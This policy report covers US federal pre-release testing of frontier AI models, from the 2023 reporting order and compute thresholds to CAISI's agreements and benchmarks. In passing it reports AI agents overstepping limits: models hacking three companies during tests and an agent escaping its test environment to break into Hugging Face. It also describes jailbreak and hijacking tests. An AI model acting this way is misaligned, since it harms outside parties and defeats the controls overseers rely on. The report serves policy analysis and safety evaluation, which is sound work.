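# Testing Frontier AI Models Before Release: US Federal Policy and What It Costs Developers

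## What pretesting is and how federal policy on it has changed since 2023

Pretesting, or pre-deployment testing, means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Since 2023 the US federal government has also sought the results in several ways. It collected promises from companies, then ordered them to report test results, then signed agreements under which federal staff test unreleased models. Since June 2026 it has offered a voluntary review in which officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with selected outside organizations.

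### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's pretesting of Astra, a model it had not yet released. The tests measured how well Astra could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, known as exploits. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for publicly known flaws. That score may overstate Astra's ability because the model may have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set of tasks from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about ("zero-days"). Human experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that broke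 out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI then compared Astra with the "Critical" threshold in its written policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at that level. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, strengthened the protections around it, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on September 3.

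OpenAI set the threshold, ran these tests and judged whether its safeguards were good enough under its own policy. Much of the argument over federal policy is about which of those jobs the government should take over.

How much a test proves depends on the target, whether a government or a company runs the test. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes testing a model that the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether the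 model would succeed against a well-defended system. However, the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

Such tests carry their own risks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

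### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones then available, so the models that qualify change as the industry advances. Small differences in wording also affect which models are covered. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the first testing promises the White House obtained, in July 2023, applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that wording excludes every model already on sale and any new one that only matches the best of them.

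Red-teaming means structured attempts by testers to make a model do harmful things or to find its flaws. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 (the 2023 order) defines it similarly and adds that testers often work in a controlled environment and with the developer (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A data center that performs 10^20 operations a second at full speed would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26. Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before any testing, but it doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

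Safeguards block users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities and, increasingly, keep the model from taking unauthorized actions. Astra's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, separate programs that scan for misuse, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task midway. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Pretesting therefore covers both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold, since a good result on one doesn't remove the need to test the other.

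An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after release, but a company that publishes them cannot do either for copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also try to train the model to stop refusing requests. Testing can therefore affect whether the public gets an open-weight model only if it happens before release.

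### Reporting, testing, waiting and licensing

People arguing about "government testing of AI" often have different arrangements in mind. It helps to ask what happens under each one if the results are bad.

The 2023 order imposed a duty to report, under which developers ran their own tests and sent the results to the government. It covered "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The duty gave officials no power to block a release, even if the results were alarming.

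In voluntary testing, a developer chooses to give government staff access to its model so they can run their own tests. If the testers find a problem, they tell the company, which decides what to do about it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of such agreements.

A waiting period is a stretch of time before release, however it is used. When a pure waiting period ends, the developer may release the model even if officials have not finished their review or dislike what they found. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (the 2026 order) sets a voluntary review window of up to 30 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier outline had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement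 last month* (2026). A waiting period can still affect a developer's plans. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, as with a new prescription drug, so release stays blocked if the government does not respond. Under a clause in the 2026 order, its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics doubt that this settles the matter. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already called the arrangement "de facto" licensing, meaning that developers in practice need the government's consent although no law requires it. A waiting period begins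 to resemble a license once officials can extend it at will, or once a developer fears the consequences of leaving early.

### What a president can order, and who carries it out

Congress has not made pretesting a legal requirement, so federal policy has rested on executive orders and agreements. In an executive order, a president can tell agencies how to use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but cannot create a new duty for private companies unless a statute supplies the authority. For the reporting duty, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. Trump's order cites no such statute for its review of models, and the review is voluntary.

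Agencies must also carry out the 2026 order with existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this leaves it unclear how they will pay for some of the new work. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks officials are mishandling its model cannot sue based on the order alone. The next president can also revoke the order unilaterally.

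Several agencies share the work:

- The Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST in turn houses the government's AI testing center, CAISI.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the 2026 order its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those with hacking abilities above a classified threshold.
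- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House office that coordinates policy on cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity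 and chemical weapons. The 2026 order's classified benchmark is a separate process, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult on it.

### The steps since 2023

| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Company commitments | Seven companies promised internal and external testing before release |
| October 30, 2023 | The 2023 order | President Biden ordered a duty to report test results |
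| August 2024 | First testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give federal testers access to major new models |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation | President Trump revoked the 2023 order |
| May 5, 2026 | New testing agreements | CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | The 2026 order | President Trump ordered a classified benchmark and a voluntary review window |
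| By August 1, 2026 | The August framework | Officials completed the detailed terms of the review and kept them unpublished |

The companies in the first row were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber threats as well as broader effects on society. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders look for and report flaws, share information about managing risks with governments and each other, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The fact sheet includes no penalty for breaking a promise, no standard for how much testing is enough, and no role for federal testers. The Biden administration presented the commitments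 as a first step, to be followed by legislation and an executive order, which came three months later.

The testing agreements outlasted the 2023 order. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. After revoking the 2023 order, Trump issued another (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the first. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

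Mythos Preview seems to have moved the administration closer to pretesting. In late April 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security concerns such models raise, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The three new agreements followed within about a week. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The order came in June, after a postponement.

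The details of the August framework are hard to study from outside. The White House planned to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Conner noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

Critics of pretesting object that it delays the release of new models and burdens smaller developers, including those that publish their weights, more than large companies.

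## The 2023 order's duty to report test results

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 is the only one of these federal steps that required developers to do anything. The requirement fits on one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and it lasted less than 15 months.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports. The duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", so it could apply before training began.

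The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria counts even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request.

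Companies had to tell the government about:

- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on red-teaming. Companies would then report the results of tests based on that guidance. Until the guidance was ready, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, using software "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication.

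Under the interim wording, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to send, and it was not required to run the test. Federal staff did not test the models under this duty either. Another part of the order directed the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI, but it did not require any company to submit a model for evaluation with those tools.

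Section 4.2(a) also didn't mention release or set a pre-launch deadline for reporting results. An official alarmed by a report could warn other agencies or call the company, but would have needed another law to stop the release.

The order also required companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. These reports could show officials who was able to train a large model before they trained one.

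### The compute thresholds

It is hard to apply a definition based on dangerous abilities to a model that nobody has tested yet, or that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, three interim thresholds applied:

- For most models, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
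- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as much.
- For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, with the machines in a single data center and network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

The cluster figure corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were then the usual choice for training large models. Real training runs don't reach the theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

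A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds another four.

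Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 6% of the threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would have had to report.

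The larger model would fall below the threshold if it were trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would take 9 × 10^25 operations. The model's design can make a bigger difference. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

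Even the method of counting operations could decide whether a developer had to report. Chips usually do the multiplication and the addition as a single step. A developer who counted that step as one operation would halve the estimate for the larger model to 6 × 10^25 and conclude that no report was due. Commerce's later proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), closed this loophole by counting the combined step as two operations. It also included later stages in training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

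The order's biological threshold covers some models that fall outside its definition of a dual-use foundation model. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion units of sequence data takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is over the threshold, but the definition requires "tens of billions" of parameters. The interim clause covers "any model" above the threshold, so the developer of such a model probably had to report anyway.

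### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. One section of the Act lets the president require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony from any person, when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers information needed for studies of how well American industry can support national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where it went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

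BIS argued in the proposed rule that makers of military aircraft, spy satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. It said the government therefore has to know how many companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also argued that the government must prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use these models themselves, for example to develop weapons.

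The objection is that this stretches a law Congress passed during the Korean War so that the military could get what it needed from industry. A company that checks whether its chatbot can help someone make a pathogen isn't supplying the military. The government wants the test results mainly to protect the public from a commercial product, and the usual way to do that is to ask Congress for a regulatory law. The military buys from nearly every industry, so if that is enough to justify safety reports with no end date, it is hard to see which industries would be exempt.

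The reply relies on the wording of the Act, in which Congress included the power to study industry and defined "national defense" to cover homeland security as well as military production. BIS also routinely uses this power to survey other industries about their employment, finances, supply chains and research. In a survey, BIS does not take a company's goods or tell it what to make.

I think the reply answers some of the questions well and others poorly, though no court appears to have ruled on it before the order ended.

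Who is training large models, on what machines and with what protection against theft is clearly relevant to what the defense industry can buy. The connection is less clear for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. BIS argued that the results would help officials decide whether the defense industry needed new investment, but that is an indirect reason for wanting to know whether a model is dangerous.

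The choice of law also helps explain why the duty stopped at reporting. The section lets the president obtain information. Its power to inspect "property" might conceivably extend to testing a model, but nothing in it lets officials block a product's release until they approve it.

Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who train large models on American cloud services. Biden used a different power for that part, basing it on a national emergency over cyberattacks, as his message to Congress explains (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*).

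### From a survey to a proposed rule

BIS issued its first demand for information on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, as a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Outsiders therefore can't tell which dangers the companies had tested for, or whether any official acted on a result. This gap is serious because no other federal exercise has compelled developers to report their tests.

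The survey was a single request, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". On September 9, 2024, BIS released a proposed rule to make the reports regular, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The public had until October 11 to comment.

Under the proposal, a company that planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations would email BIS by the next quarterly deadline. A notice due on April 15, for instance, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters, so one large training run could require nearly two years of filings.

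The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and anyone in the United States. Universities counted as companies. But BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the limit for models.

The proposal changed several of the order's terms:

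| | The 2023 order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | The same, through a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with links over 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second, with links over 300 gigabits a second and no single-site condition |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
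| Red-team results | From tests based on NIST's guidance, once it existed | From "relevant" tests, with no mention of NIST's guidance |
| Other subjects | None | Other information on safety, reliability or national security risks |

The change to red-team results matters because, without common guidance, each company would go on choosing its own tests, and officials would struggle to compare companies' reports. The extra subject in the last row widened the duty considerably. BIS said the order required this subject, but the order's list doesn't include it. The proposal also allowed BIS to ask about matters outside the list.

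Quarterly reporting was also a poor fit for pretesting because results could arrive after a model's release. Suppose a company answered BIS's questions in May, finished red-teaming a new model in June and released it in early July. Its next notice would be due on July 15, and it would then have 30 days to answer a new set of questions. The test results could reach the government in August, more than a month after the release. The six-month look-ahead would have warned officials about training runs, but not about release dates.

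*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

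### The revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Three days later he issued "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which started the review of agencies' earlier work. He cited that second order in December 2025, in an order on state AI laws that presents American leadership in AI as a route to "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

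The stated complaint was that Biden's policy held American companies back. That objection is to a whole approach, so it is hard to check against the reporting duty alone. The duty did not require companies to wait, so it could not directly delay a release. But complying took staff time and required companies to hand over commercial secrets. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

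Once the order was revoked, Commerce no longer had instructions to demand reports, and the proposed rule no longer had a policy to carry out. The Defense Production Act remained, as did the older executive order that lets Commerce survey industry. A later president could therefore bring back the reporting requirement without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in effect because they were voluntary.

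### Whether the threshold would still work

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for compute thresholds because developers have made models more capable by training them with more compute, and more capable models can do more harm. But it also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

At the time, forecasters mostly worried that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group, projected that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 103 to 306 models to pass the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. BIS also expected the number of covered companies to grow, and suggested that updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

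By late 2026 there was evidence that the interim threshold also had the opposite problem of missing capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). The figure includes training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter. All of those models would have fallen below the threshold, however dangerous their abilities.

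The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also described how a threshold that covers one model could later miss an equally capable one. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because better methods let other developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

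The proposed rule might have covered some of these models indirectly. If a company did a single training run over the limit or bought a large enough cluster, BIS could have sent it questions about its dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by their abilities, not by compute. But BIS also wrote that it meant the duty to apply only to models that met the technical conditions, so a company could have argued that its smaller models were exempt. A developer that rented its computing power might also have argued that it never possessed a cluster.

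Commerce could instead have lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would have covered the trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, but it would also have covered many models with no unusual abilities and required more developers to file reports.

Measuring a different part of training would not solve the problem either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, as Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied, so the comparisons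 are rough.

Kaplan proposes instead that independent evaluators who can see inside the laboratories assess what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they perform. The 2026 order also selects models by ability, using a classified threshold for hacking. Officials could find a model's compute in its training plan, but someone has to test the model to determine its abilities, and testers need access to it first.

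## How federal testers get a model and what their tests show

Federal testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so the process starts with an agreement between the developer and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI then gets access to the model, chooses and runs its tests, tells the developer what it found and writes a report, which the public may never see.

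### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Two months later, President Biden made this kind of testing an official task. His national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models for abilities that might threaten national security. The memorandum bound agencies, not companies, so the institute could meet the target only if developers cooperated.

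Experts in testing language models usually know little about subjects like nuclear weapons, and much of what the government knows about those subjects is secret. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in experts from elsewhere in government. The founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new tests and to work together on risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

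The May 5, 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are part of this arrangement. NIST explained that staff from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the task force. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for subjects like weapons design because a good test question can reveal what the government knows. Sending such a question to a company's ordinary servers would disclose that knowledge.

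Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that developers can withdraw at any time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that other government officials, like the companies, have no legal duty to listen to CAISI. The same article reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

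### What the developer provides

Testers need different versions of a model for different questions. To measure what the model can do, they need a version without safeguards. If a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but its safeguards block half of those, a test of the public version would record a score of 30, even though anyone who got around the safeguards would have a model that scores 60. Testers who want to know how well the safeguards work need the version that customers will get.

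NIST says developers "frequently", but not necessarily always, give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed recent public account of how the center works, describes tests in which safeguards were reduced but not fully removed. CAISI compared the abilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with those of three American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as programs that scan requests for signs of misuse. The refusals that developers had trained into the models were still active, so the scores may be somewhat lower than what a determined attacker could get.

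CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services instead of running its own copies. This lets a company keep control of its weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. But when testers access an unreleased model this way, they have to trust the developer that it is the same model the developer will release. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers.

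British testers have sometimes had deeper access. When they tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, they could use versions trained to help without refusing and could read the reasoning of the program that monitored for misuse. They found more than a dozen weaknesses. Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarized the work, says this access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses and helped OpenAI fix them faster.

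### Designing and running the tests

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026. Readers can learn more about CAISI's methods from this assessment than from its work on unreleased American models, because those results are mostly secret.

CAISI used two main sets of hacking tasks. University researchers built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and OpenAI also used it on Astra. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible achievements, ranging from reaching the flawed code to running any command the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of available achievements the model reaches across all the flaws, so partial progress counts. The second set, CTF-Archive, is CAISI's own collection of 285 difficult security puzzles,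 each scored only as solved or unsolved.

CAISI also tested programming with PortBench, a private set of tasks in which a model has to rewrite a tool in a different programming language. These were some of the scores, in percent:

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

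Which model is best at hacking depends on the test. Mythos Preview was far ahead at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles. An official deciding whether a model was dangerous enough for special treatment could get a different answer by choosing different tasks.

Small gaps may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 2.6 points on ExploitBench, and each score has a margin of 1.1 points. If those margins are standard errors, as they are in CAISI's charts, the standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points. The gap would then have to be about 3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

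CAISI compares models across many tests using item response theory, a method that exam boards also use. The method estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model *d* points ahead of another has 10^(*d*/400) times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points ahead then has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds 91% of the time, while a model 200 points ahead has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and succeeds 76% of the time.

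By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Overall, it performed as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The assessment also shows why it helps to have someone other than the developer run the tests. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A model can score misleadingly well on a public test if it saw the tasks in training, which was also OpenAI's worry about Astra, but nobody outside CAISI has seen CAISI's test.

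To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose. It tried them first as written, and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But when CAISI gave it 10 of the ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused, even though it was writing working attacks. Its safeguards seem to depend more on how malicious a request sounds than on what the output could do.

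CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. It planted the attacks in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted attack longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

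In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. Scale says the government chose the subject. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since many processes that make a useful chemical can also make a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got around 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company withholds the data so that models can't learn the answers.

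### What the tests have changed

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024. One was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and public jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The other was OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out after the launch, so nobody could consult it when deciding whether to use o1 from the first day.

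Neither test is known to have changed the model or delayed its release. That may have been reasonable, since the hacking score showed a modest improvement on tasks that were already public, and jailbreaks also worked on competitors' models. The tests mostly showed that a government team could get a model early and finish useful work on it in time.

Better evidence that testing has an effect comes from 2025, when CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its users. In some conditions, an attacker could take remote control of the agent's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the model, and it worked about half the time. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix may have come after the product was available, in which case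 it supports government testing in general but not testing before release.

OpenAI described its work with the two institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and Anthropic published a similar post. NIST said that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. The improvements appear to be real, but because the institutes worked together, it is hard to tell how much the American government contributed.

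Less has been published about federal testing in 2026 than in earlier years, although CAISI probably did more of it. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were unreleased at the time, or about two a month since the first agreements. Transformer checked the system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The cards list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

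This may have an innocent explanation. CAISI's findings might be classified, the companies might have promised not to publish them, or CAISI might have concentrated on measuring the models' abilities and left testing the safeguards to the British. CAISI might also have found less. An outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

CAISI also seems to have had little influence on that summer's most important decisions. It apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in June, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on what officials did. There is no clear public case of a CAISI test delaying a release on its own.

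### What a result can prove

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a computer once has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been held back by the prompt, the tools, the time limit or bad luck. This makes it much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

Testers can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries 10 times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. After 10 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 26%. After 100 failures in a row, that limit falls to about 3%, which might still be too high if the attack would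 be disastrous.

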